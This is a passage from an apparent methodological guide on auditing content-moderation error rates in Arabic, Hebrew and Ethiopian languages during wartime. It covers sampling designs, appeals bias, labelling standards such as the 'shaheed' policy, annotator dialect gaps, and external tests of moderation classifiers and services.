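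Measuring missed violations still takes many reviews. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96,000 randomly chosen posts. They recommend first using a classifier to sort the untouched posts into bins by how likely each is to break the rule. Reviewers read a pilot sample of perhaps 50 posts from each bin. The auditor then assigns the remaining reviews in proportion to N × s, where N is the number of posts in the bin and s is the standard deviation of the pilot judgements. Mixed bins therefore get more reviews for their size than bins where nearly every post is innocent.

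In a test on 1.7 million comments from news sites, this cut the number of reviews from 2,247 to about 940. On six Reddit forums, the estimated savings ranged from 15% to 42%, even though the researchers had trained the classifier on a different forum. A poor classifier saves less work but does not bias the estimate, because people make the final judgements and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

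However, relying too heavily on the scores can make sampling less efficient. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested designs that pick individual items more often when a model's score suggests an error. On a small breast cancer dataset, badly aligned scores made this slightly less efficient than random sampling. Using the same method within separate strata was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, though strata did not help on every dataset. In a moderation audit, a classifier that handles Palestinian Arabic poorly may give low scores to real threats in that dialect, so the low-scoring bins also need a reasonable number of reviews.

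### Appeals as evidence

Platforms' appeals records already contain many decisions that someone has checked twice, but they cover only people who appealed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier choice determines which cases have a known outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, so it cannot tell how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

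Suppose users appealed 2,000 of the 20,000 removals in the worked example and the platform reversed 1,000. Applying that 50% reversal rate to all removals would give 10,000 mistakes, compared with about 6,000 from the random sample. Reweighting the appeals to resemble all removals may not fix this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail in such cases.

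The reversal rate also depends on how hard it is to appeal. *AppealMod* (2023) describes an experiment on Reddit in which banned users had to provide more information before a moderator read their appeal. Moderators saw 30% of the initial appeals but granted about as many appeals as in the control group, so the reversal rate among the appeals they read roughly tripled, although nothing about the original bans had changed.

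An auditor can detect this bias by comparing the reversal rate with the error rate in a random sample of removals. The auditor can also check what share of removals users could appeal in each language, and what share they did appeal. Meta offers no appeal for some of the most serious violations and says it may not review every appeal during busy periods, which a war would surely bring.

Appeals can still provide a minimum error rate. If the 1,000 reversals in the example were all real corrections, at least 5% of the removals were wrong, regardless of who appealed. Agarwal and colleagues show how such a minimum can disprove a company's claim. If a platform promised that no more than 3% of a million removals would be wrong but reversed 47,000 on appeal, it missed its target unless more than about 36% of those reversals were mistaken. The auditor has to exclude posts that the platform restored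 for other reasons, such as a bulk restoration after withdrawing a faulty classifier. These minimums cannot establish a gap between languages, because speakers of one language may appeal less.

### Posts that are missing, misfiled or hidden

A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a moderation auditor can still read a removed post if the platform kept a copy. Often the platform has not kept one or will not share it. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content needed for an independent review in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. Wei and colleagues lacked complete records of removed Reddit comments, so they had to assume that every removal was right. They could then estimate the most that moderators could have caught, but not how many removals were wrongful.

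The auditor should report, for each language, how many of the sampled posts reviewers cannot open. The best remedy for missing posts is to draw the sample every day during the conflict and copy the posts at once, under strict controls on access. For past events, the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates by assuming that none or all of the missing removals were mistakes. If 200 of 1,000 sampled removals are missing and reviewers find 240 mistakes among the other 800, the true share of mistakes in the sample is between 24% and 44%. Dropping the missing posts would give 30% and hide the uncertainty.

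Language detection can mislabel posts in a dialect, posts that mix languages, and Arabic typed in Latin letters. Suppose 100,000 innocent Arabic posts were labelled English or "unknown", and the platform wrongly removed 2,000 of them. Adding all 100,000 to the worked example would raise the false positive rate from 0.31% to 0.39%. Warning signs include a large "unknown" category and a surprising amount of French or English from accounts that usually post in Arabic. The auditor should sample posts from the region under every language label and have native speakers record the actual language. A post that turns out to be Arabic counts towards the Arabic total, with the weight of the group the auditor drew it from.

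If the platform logs only removals, hidden comments and demoted posts look untouched, so auditors count each innocent one as a correct decision. If the platform in the example had also hidden 10,000 comments, 6,800 of them innocent, wrongful actions would rise from 6,000 to 12,800 and the false positive rate would more than double, to 0.65%.

Unusually few views can be a sign of demotion, but the topic or a communications blackout could also explain them. Classifier scores and a dated history of thresholds are much better evidence. With those, an auditor could identify comments from Ramallah that scored above 25% after Meta lowered its threshold in October 2023, even if no log recorded that Meta hid them. The auditor can then sample the hidden comments as a third stratum.

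### Duplicates, mass reporting and new vocabulary

A single mistake can account for a large part of a sample if it is repeated. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 removals were copies of one news video that someone had wrongly added to an image bank, and another 1,000 removals were also mistakes. The error rate is 30% with the copies and about 7% without them. The higher rate describes what users lost, while the lower one better reflects how the rest of the system performed. An auditor should use file fingerprints or near-identical text to find the copies, then publish both rates.

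A post can also appear several times in the logs if the platform removes it, restores it and removes it again, as Meta did with the post about Raya Kobo. The auditor should decide in advance which decision to count for each post, such as the first. Organised reporting also distorts the sample, because it sends one side's posts to review far more often. It may appear as a burst of reports from the same accounts within minutes. Those removals belong in the total because users did lose their posts, but separate results for user reports, classifiers and image banks would show how much of a gap came from organised reporting.

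Vocabulary changes quickly in wartime, so a sample from before the war could make a classifier look accurate when it is failing on the posts that now matter most. Comparing the most common words in the sample with those in the latest week's posts would reveal the problem. Searching for posts with a prepared list of keywords would not solve it, because the list will miss terms nobody thought to include.

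The auditor should treat each week as a stratum and review extra posts from the first weeks of fighting. Violations can also become more common during a conflict. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% of views in late 2025 to 0.20% by mid-2026, which Meta attributed to "real world events". The auditor therefore needs fresh samples of the posts that moderation left up. Pinterest, for example, draws a new sample every day.

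Auditors should also report results for each week. If 5% of removals were wrong in each of twelve weeks of a quarter and 40% were wrong in the week war broke out, the quarterly figure would be under 8%, assuming the same number of removals each week.

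## Deciding which removals were wrong

After drawing a random sample of posts, someone has to decide whether each removal was a mistake. The error rate depends on who decides and what standard they apply, since different standards can lead to different judgments of the same post. An auditor can ask whether a post broke the platform's written policy, whether removing it was compatible with international law on free expression, or whether the people affected think it should have stayed up.

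### One photograph, three standards

*Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, an opinion the Oversight Board published in March 2024 at Meta's request, gives the example of a user who posts a photograph of a protest without a clear caption. Several placards in the photograph name a dead man who is on Meta's list of dangerous individuals and call him *shaheed*.

Meta used to ban calling a listed person *shaheed*, without its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Removing a post that did so was correct under that rule.

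Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* contains the company's July 2024 commitment to a narrower rule, under which Meta removes such a post only if it breaks the policy in some other way or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. The word alone would no longer justify removing the photograph. However, Meta also bans "unclear or contextless" references to listed people, and this photograph has no caption, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether to remove it.

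The legal standard comes from Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A restriction on expression must rest on a clear and accessible rule, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. To be necessary, it must be the least intrusive measure that achieves the aim. The treaty binds states, but Meta has committed to respecting human rights, and the Oversight Board applies the same tests to the company's policies.

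Removing the photograph served the legitimate aim of preventing violence. It was harder to justify on clarity, because Meta's list is secret and its public rules did not explain that the exceptions excluded *shaheed*. Most of the Board concluded that the blanket ban was unnecessary, because Meta could prevent harm by removing only posts with further signs of praise or violence. By that reasoning, removing the photograph under the ban was wrong. In the minority, some members thought the ban was justified because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify attackers, and others wanted better data on the harm and the wrongful removals before loosening the rule.

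The affected communities may disagree even more sharply. A Palestinian who was at the protest may see the photograph as a record of the event, while the family of someone the dead man killed may see it as a tribute to a murderer. Advocacy groups also split over the Board's opinion. *A step in the right direction*, by the digital rights group Access Now, welcomed an end to the blanket ban, whereas CyberWell's *Shaheed* described the opinion as loosening a policy against glorifying violence. An auditor who consults "the community" has to specify which one and check who replied. Of the 101 public comments the Board accepted, 72 came from the United States and Canada, and only 15 from the Middle East and North Africa.

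The standard an audit uses determines which removals it counts as errors. The Board found that the blanket ban led to unjustified removals in two ways. Meta removed posts that used *shaheed* for a listed person without praising anyone, such as a complaint about potholes in a road named after him. The ban also made moderators and software more likely to remove posts about people who were not on the list. An audit based on the written policy would count only the second group as errors. The first group could be very large, because Meta told the Board that *shaheed* probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase.

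Posts that are still online cannot show how many removals were wrong. After October 2023, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word, and only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza. This is good evidence of how people normally use the word, but the review could not include posts that Meta had already removed.

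### How Arabic speakers judged deleted posts

In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen applied two of these standards to the same posts. In May 2021, one of the researchers asked roughly 10,000 Facebook followers, most of them Arabs, to submit posts that Facebook had deleted. People shared the request widely, and the researchers kept 448 of the 588 responses. About 82% of these posts concerned the conflict, and 41% were about Hamas and other Palestinian armed or political groups or their leaders. Of the contributors, 44% were from Egypt and only 4% were from the Palestinian territories.

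The researchers then hired 106 annotators from Arab countries through a crowdsourcing platform. Ten people judged each post, without knowing that it came from Facebook or that Facebook had deleted it. They said whether the post broke any of Facebook's rules, which they read in a translated summary, and whether they personally thought it should be removed. The researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of them wrong.

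| Votes on each post | Judged by Facebook's rules | Judged by personal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven of ten against removal | 53% of posts | 62% |
| Split four to six either way | 15% | 22% |
| At least seven of ten for removal | 33% | 16% |

The annotators agreed more when they applied the written rules than when they gave their personal opinions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.52 for the rules and 0.37 for personal opinion. The rules still left a lot to interpretation, even among people who shared a language.

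The share of deletions judged wrong depends as much on how many annotators must agree as on the question they are asked. By Facebook's rules, 28% of the deletions were wrong if all ten annotators must find no violation, and 53% were wrong if seven are enough. Neither figure is Facebook's error rate for Arabic, because the contributors chose which posts to send in, and 93% of them considered Facebook highly biased.

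The annotators mostly agreed that posts attacking Jews or other groups broke the rules, often even when they would have left a post up themselves, so they were not simply siding with the Palestinians. They differed from Facebook mainly over support for Palestinians and Palestinian armed groups. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten annotators wanted it removed. Facebook may still have applied its ban on praise correctly. The annotators had only a one-sentence definition of that ban and no list of the people it covered, so the 53% figure reflects their understanding of Facebook's rules and may differ from how often Facebook misapplied them. The study also had no Israeli annotators, and all the posts came from one side of the conflict.

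### Reviewers who do not know the dialect

Moderators often have to judge content in Arabic dialects they do not speak, and Elswah found that the same is true of people who label training data for technology companies. One moderator said most mistakes at work came from not understanding the language. Another, at TikTok, had to judge about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each.

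In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. One said their company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Attempts to send posts to moderators who understood them often failed because software could not identify the language. Another specialist described a word that means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another, so annotators from different regions label the same post differently. Training a model on one label per post discards that difference.

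Unsuitable annotators can miss abuse too. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that the mostly male gig workers companies recruit would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, but that women who had received such comments recognised them as part of a pattern of harassment.

These accounts come from insiders, but Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) measured a related effect in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*. They scored texts from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal Arabic, and checked how often all the annotators chose the same label. Excluding tasks where annotators had to name the dialect, agreement fell significantly in eight of twelve comparisons as the text became more dialectal.

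The fall was most consistent for harmless texts. Keleg and colleagues suggest that a reader can tell a post is offensive from one familiar insult, but has to understand the whole post to be sure it is harmless. They have not tested this explanation, but if it is right, it would be a serious problem for an audit of wrongful removals, which depends on recognising harmless posts. They also cite earlier research in which annotators were more lenient about possible hate speech in their own dialect. Reviewers who speak a different dialect may therefore be too quick to uphold a removal.

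Existing datasets often don't include enough information to check for this. In *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni found that many dataset creators described their annotators only as native Arabic speakers, without naming a dialect.

### How an audit can miss a quarter of the mistakes

Suppose 400 of 1,000 removals in an Arabic dialect were wrong. The reviewers do not know the dialect, so they recognise only 300 of these mistakes and uphold the other 100. If they also uphold all 600 correct removals, the audit reports an error rate of 30% instead of 40%. Now suppose the audit's Hebrew reviewers find all 350 mistakes among 1,000 Hebrew removals. The audit would then report a higher error rate for Hebrew, at 35%, than for the Arabic dialect, even though the dialect's true rate is higher.

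The missing 100 mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. If a classifier learned its mistakes from people who misread local slang, as BSR suspected of Meta's Arabic classifiers, reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge will uphold those mistakes. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 removals involved local slang and all the missed mistakes were among them:

| | Removals | Actually wrong | Reported as wrong |
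|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with local slang | 300 | 200 (67%) | 100 (33%) |
| Other posts | 700 | 200 (29%) | 200 (29%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |

The platform's error rate on posts with slang is more than twice its rate on other posts, but the audit makes the two look nearly equal. An engineer reading the audit would have little reason to retrain the classifier on slang, where it most needs improvement.

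Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overturn correct removals. If they wrongly overturned 100 of the 600 correct removals as well, the audit would report the right total of 400, but the platform would have been right to remove a quarter of the posts it listed as errors.

An auditor can estimate how many wrong removals the first reviewers upheld by having native speakers recheck a random sample of the upheld removals. In the original example, the first reviewers upheld 700 removals, of which 100 were wrong. Native speakers who reread 140 of the 700 should find about 20 mistakes. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 100 wrong removals, with a margin of error of about 40.

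### When native speakers disagree

People who know the dialect can still disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one as sexist or not. All the annotators were born in the relevant country, lived there and were citizens. In their first pilot, the researchers had screened people only by residence, and some of those they admitted gave markedly different labels from the rest.

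Each of the three annotators was right about at least 95% of the comments that had an obvious answer, but they split two to one on 34% of the whole collection. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist, and another called 55% sexist. Both did well on the obvious comments, so carelessness is unlikely, and they probably had different thresholds for what counts as sexist.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested how well several models matched the majority label. They used Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the two results, with 1 as a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80, and AraBERT, a smaller Arabic model they trained on the comments, scored 0.77. Despite similar scores, the models tended to err in opposite directions. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments it wrongly called sexist. Many of these were religious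 advice about modest dress, which the annotators mostly did not consider sexist. AraBERT and a similar model, MARBERT, more often missed real sexism. They missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators had called sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A platform that chose between such models by their overall scores could end up with more over-enforcement or more under-enforcement without realising it.

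These models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments that annotators disagreed about, compared with 9% to 23% of the others. Some of the errors on the disputed comments reflect that disagreement, since one annotator in three also rejected the majority's answer on each of them.

The 34% figure would not apply to wartime posts, because the comments were about gender and the researchers deliberately added ones that were likely to be sexist. Most models did worst on Egyptian comments, but each dialect had its own annotators, so the researchers could not tell whether the comments were harder, the models were worse at Egyptian Arabic, or the Egyptian annotators judged sexism differently. An audit with separate Arabic and Hebrew panels could likewise mistake a difference between the panels for a difference between the classifiers. If the Hebrew panel were more inclined to see violations, it would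 uphold more removals and make the Hebrew classifier look more accurate.

### A labelling procedure

The auditor should start by collecting the rules that applied on each date, including moderators' internal instructions and the list of designated people and groups. Without the list, reviewers cannot reliably apply the terrorism policy. Meta has shown the Oversight Board the top tier of its list but not the two lower ones.

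Native speakers of each dialect who have passed a test on clear-cut cases should then judge the posts. If a dialect has few available reviewers, they should judge the most dialectal posts first, as Keleg and colleagues recommend, because speakers of other dialects can usually understand posts in near-standard Arabic. Reviewers need enough time, and their names should stay confidential, since either side in the conflict may want to punish them for their decisions.

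The panel should include people from more than one side of the conflict. Some Israelis read Palestinian Arabic well, but others will need a translation with notes by a native speaker, and the auditor should record which panelists used one. The auditor should publish each group's results separately, because in a single vote, a group with a majority on the panel would decide every case if its members voted together.

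Reviewers should not know what the platform decided, so the auditor should shuffle removed posts with posts the platform took no action on, and hide the classifier's score, any appeal and the author's name. Reviewers do need to see the date, any image and the post being replied to, because these can change what a post means. In one of Bazaid and Zubiaga's comparisons, every system missed the same 14 sexist comments, six of which were sexist only in the context of the video or the surrounding thread.

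Each reviewer should say separately whether the post broke the written rule and whether it should have stayed up, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. Specialists in freedom of expression should apply the legal test, using the native speakers' explanation of what the post meant. Some reviewers should read both Arabic and Hebrew and judge posts in both languages, to show whether the Arabic and Hebrew panels differ in strictness.

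The auditor should keep every individual label, even if reviewers later discuss a post and change their minds, and report an error rate for each standard. The results for 1,000 removals might look like this:

| Standard | Removals judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Written policy on the day | 250 |
| Article 19(3) | 400 |
| Majority of Palestinian reviewers | 550 |
| Majority of Israeli reviewers | 200 |

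If all 250 removals that were wrong under the policy also failed the legal test, the other 150 that failed it were correct under the policy, and only changing the policy would prevent them.

The legal test is less useful for posts that the platform left up. Article 19(3) sets out when restricting speech is permissible, not when it is required, so the auditor cannot use it to calculate a false negative rate. To identify missed violations, the auditor has to rely on the written policy and the judgement of the people the posts threaten.

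### If no label is neutral

No panel can produce a neutral label for the protest photograph, and people on either side could reject any audit on the ground that nobody is neutral about the war. An audit can still compare moderation errors in the two languages if it applies the same standards to both and shows how much the result depends on disputed posts.

Suppose Palestinian and Israeli reviewers agree that 300 of 1,000 Arabic removals were wrong, agree that 500 were right and disagree about 200. The error rate is then between 30% and 50%, depending on who is right about the disputed posts. If they agree that 100 of 1,000 Hebrew removals were wrong and disagree about another 100, the Hebrew rate is between 10% and 20%. Arabic then has the higher error rate however the disputes are settled. If they disagreed about 300 of the Hebrew removals, the Hebrew range would be 10% to 40%. The two ranges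 would overlap, and the auditor would have to report that the comparison depends on whose judgement the reader accepts.

The auditor can also check whether reviewers apply a standard consistently by giving them pairs of invented posts that differ only in which side is speaking. A reviewer who accepts a prayer for a dead Palestinian gunman but not the same prayer for an Israeli who attacked Palestinians, or the reverse, is applying two standards. The auditor could then show how the error rates change without that reviewer's labels.

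## Testing classifiers from outside the platform

The sampling and labelling methods described so far depend on a platform's logs. Researchers without these logs can still test classifiers in three main ways. They can run a classifier on public posts they have collected, compare its results on test sentences they write to differ in one feature, or post test messages from accounts they control and watch what the platform does.

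| Design | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring collected posts | How often an available classifier errs on real posts | Posts the platform removed before anyone collected them |
| Scoring written sentences | Whether one feature, such as the name of a group, changes the result | How often people write such sentences, and so the error rate users face |
| Posting from controlled accounts | What the live system does with a message | The effects of user reports and of an account's history |

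Platforms usually keep their own classifiers private, so most outside tests use models that anyone can download or rent. These tests show what mistakes those models make in a language. Only Meta can check whether its own classifiers make the same mistakes.

### An audit in Amharic and Afan Oromo

Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, tested three classifiers on posts in Amharic and in Afan Oromo, the Ethiopian language with the most first-language speakers. The 951 public posts came from Facebook, X and TikTok between 2020 and 2025. Political activists, influencers and ordinary users wrote them about events such as the Tigray war and the conflicts in the Amhara and Oromia regions. Two people labelled each post as hate, counterspeech (which challenges hate) or neutral, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97). After Chala excluded cases that did not fit a yes-or-no decision,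 838 posts remained, 470 in Amharic and 368 in Afan Oromo.

Perspective API, a general-purpose service from Google, scores comments for toxicity but supports neither language. Chala took AfroXLMR, a model for African languages, and trained it further on Amharic posts from AfriHate, a collection of labelled posts in African languages. The third classifier, Amharic mBERT, works only in Amharic.

| Classifier | Language | Posts scored | Precision | Recall |
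|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, original text | Both | 0 of 838 | – | – |
| Perspective API, English translation | Amharic | 409 of 470 | 100% | 11% |
| Perspective API, English translation | Afan Oromo | 278 of 368 | 100% | 9% |
| AfroXLMR trained on AfriHate | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 91% | 64% |
| AfroXLMR trained on AfriHate | Afan Oromo | 368 of 368 | 94% | 17% |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 86% | 56% |
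| Amharic mBERT | Afan Oromo | 0 of 368 | – | – |

The number of posts scored, which Chala calls coverage, matters because a language that no classifier can process looks the same in a platform's totals as a language without hate speech. Translating the posts into English hardly helped, even though people did the translation. Perspective API caught 52 of the 502 hateful posts it scored in English. Its recall was 10%, or 9% if the hateful posts it did not score are counted as misses.

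Amharic mBERT did much worse on Chala's posts than in its developers' test. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 on the posts, compared with 0.92 in the developers' test, which used data like its training data.

Chala concluded that every classifier erred mainly by missing hateful posts. AfroXLMR missed 119 of 331 hateful posts in Amharic (36%) and 221 of 266 in Afan Oromo (83%). These figures may be somewhat too high, because Chala masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which removed some of the clearest signs of hate.

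Counterspeech made up 17 of the 20 Amharic posts that AfroXLMR wrongly flagged and 20 of the 29 that Amharic mBERT did. Chala also reports that Amharic mBERT flagged counterspeech almost as often as hate, which it flagged 56% of the time. If so, only about 40 of the 139 non-hateful Amharic posts were counterspeech, too few to explain its share of the model's errors. The model would have flagged roughly half of the counterspeech but only about one in ten neutral posts.

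Such mistakes also change what people write. A volunteer fact-checker told Chala that they sometimes avoided a phrase, even when they needed it, because they feared the system would penalize the post. A collection of public posts cannot include what people decided not to publish.

### Reworking the Ethiopian counts

AfroXLMR's precision was more than 90% largely because 71% of the posts in the sample were hateful, which left few harmless posts to flag by mistake. High precision here does not necessarily mean that the model rarely flags harmless posts. The results in the table are recalculated from Chala's counts, and Chala does not report the false positive rates or the precision at 1% prevalence.

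| AfroXLMR trained on AfriHate | Amharic | Afan Oromo |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 331 | 266 |
| Hateful posts caught | 212 | 45 |
| Non-hateful posts | 139 | 102 |
| Non-hateful posts wrongly flagged | 20 | 3 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 3% |
| Precision in the sample | 91% | 94% |
| Precision if 1% of posts were hateful | 4.3% | 5.5% |

The count of three wrongful flags in Afan Oromo is inferred from the model's precision of 94%. The model flagged 45 hateful posts correctly, and three is the only whole number of wrongful flags that would give that precision.

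At 1% prevalence, the model would catch about 640 hateful posts in every 100,000 Amharic posts and wrongly flag about 14,200 others.

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem. Chala chose posts from heated political discussions, which are not representative of everything people write in Amharic. Counterspeech is harder to classify than a post about football. The false positive rate for everyday posts is therefore probably well below 14%, which would make precision in everyday use higher than 4%.

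The difference between the languages is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small numbers. The 95% Wilson intervals for the false positive rates are about 9% to 21% in Amharic and 1% to 8% in Afan Oromo. But the intervals do not account for differences in what Chala collected in each language. If the Amharic sample had more counterspeech, that alone would raise its false positive rate.

A classifier can therefore wrongly flag more posts in the language it covers better, while leaving speakers of the other largely unprotected. AfroXLMR flagged few harmless posts in Afan Oromo because it flagged few posts at all, only 48 of 368. False positive rates alone would suggest that Afan Oromo speakers fare better.

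Chala attributes the model's failure in Afan Oromo to a lack of training data. But the model was trained only on Amharic posts, and the two languages use different scripts, so the test shows how poorly training in Amharic carried over to Afan Oromo. A model trained on Afan Oromo might catch far more hate speech but also wrongly flag more posts.

### Random samples of real posts

A random sample avoids the problem of hand-picked posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with nearly every public tweet from one day in September 2022, about 375 million. They left out retweets and drew 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, including Arabic but not Hebrew, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English. Three people labelled each sampled tweet.

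The researchers ran public hate speech classifiers on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. They measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores about the same as the prevalence of hate in the test data. The average score across all languages, countries and models was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and only 9% on the random tweets.

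| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 90% | 19% | 10% |
| English | 95% | 59% | 10% |
| French | 97% | 40% | 38% |
| German | 96% | 54% | 19% |

Perspective API looks three times as good in English as in Arabic on academic datasets, but it does equally badly in both on random tweets. An auditor could therefore find a large gap between two languages, or none, with the same classifier, depending on the test data. Average precision also tends to be higher where hate is more common, so even the differences in the last column don't reflect classifier quality alone. Those results are less certain because the random samples contained few hateful tweets.

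Classifiers often gave high scores to tweets that were rude but not hateful, and to tweets that mentioned hate without endorsing it. In one tweet of the second kind, the user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Classifiers may make the same mistake with wartime posts that quote threats to condemn them.

More training data may not be enough to close the gaps. Across eight languages and four countries, Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance on random tweets. Performance was better where academic datasets focused on the groups that people attacked on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. With only twelve data points, this is only suggestive, but it gives developers a reason to check which groups their wartime training data cover. For example, a large Arabic dataset about sexism may do little to help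 a classifier recognise threats against Israelis.

In a larger follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used 540,000 tweets from the same day and counted a tweet as hateful only if it met Twitter's own definition. They found that 0.25% of German tweets were hateful, compared with 1% in HateDay. HateDay also counted attacks on political groups, which probably explains much of the difference. An outside test that defines hate speech more broadly than the platform does will count some posts that the platform's rules allow as missed violations.

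Arabic prevalence was also 0.25% under Twitter's definition, a quarter of the 1% assumed in many of the examples above. At that prevalence, the false discovery rate in those examples would rise from 55% to 83%. The 0.25% comes from a single day, more than a year before the war in Gaza, and covers only hate speech, so wartime prevalence could be much higher.

The follow-up also tested GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model than the one Bazaid and Zubiaga used. When it caught a large share of hate, its precision was very low. Conventional classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should review first, because about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they scored highest. That ranking worked less well in some languages. In a simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators prevented much of the exposure to hate in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar reduction,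 partly because it had more tweets.

### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation software from technology companies. Outsiders can send text to the same systems that paying customers use and receive scores. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective API. In 2024, they sent about five million English queries using four datasets of hateful and harmless text.

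The table compares two of those datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

| Service | Civil Comments: false positive / false negative rate | Social Bias Inference Corpus: false positive / false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
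| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 9% / 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 21.8% / 55% |

Google's service caught almost all the explicit hate in Civil Comments but also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. All five services missed a larger share of implied hate than of explicit hate. Perspective API's false positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 42.3%, depending on the dataset.

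The researchers then tested whether the name of a group was enough to change a score. In each sentence, they replaced a word for a minority with a word for the corresponding majority and changed nothing else. They compared about 25,700 sentence pairs built from templates and about 9,200 based on real posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. That difference would raise a harmless sentence from 0.5, well below many thresholds, to 0.74.

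Tests on collected text and tests on paired sentences can give different results. Google's error rates on collected text had led Hartmann and colleagues to expect the paired test to show a strong bias against Muslims, but it did not. They suggested that related words such as "Islam" might have caused the earlier errors. In a conflict, swapping "Palestinian" for "Israeli" would likewise not show how a classifier handles *shaheed*, Gaza or the name of a mosque. An auditor needs collected posts to find the problem words and paired sentences to confirm which of them change the decision.

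### Language models and the choice of system

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems: four general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large) and dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. Each hateful test sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of about 55 hostile phrases and, optionally, a call to action. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. The test also included positive and neutral sentences to check for false positives, for a total of about 1.3 million sentences, all in English.

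Scores for identical text varied widely between systems. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool. For hateful sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. Each system uses its own scale and threshold, so these averages are not error rates. Fasching and Lelkes estimated from the results that Mistral's tool flagged text above 0.63 and OpenAI's above 0.40. At those thresholds, OpenAI's tool would flag a sentence with a score of 0.5, but Mistral's would not.

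Most systems gave very low scores to positive sentences without slurs, but Mistral's tool and Perspective API averaged about 0.1. Mistral's tool scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02. Mistral's scores apparently depended on the group named, and OpenAI's on the tone of the sentence. A wartime audit could test for the same difference with a harmless sentence such as "Hamas officials reopened the water plant."

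All seven systems are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to current models. The results depended so much on the choice of system that auditors need to test every language again when the model changes.

A classifier's results depend on its instructions as well as its model. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested models on three Arabic dialects and found that instructions in English produced better results than instructions in Arabic in 34 of 40 comparisons. A broader definition of sexism led to more false positives. An outsider could therefore use the same model as Meta and still get different error rates, unless Meta disclosed its instructions. Training for a dialect did not reliably give an extra advantage in that dialect. A model adapted to Moroccan Arabic beat a closely related model on all three dialects, but its lead was largest in Moroccan under only two of four sets of instructions. *ArabicDialectSafety*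 (2026) offers another benchmark for testing safety classifiers on Arabic dialects.

### Writing matched tests in Arabic and Hebrew

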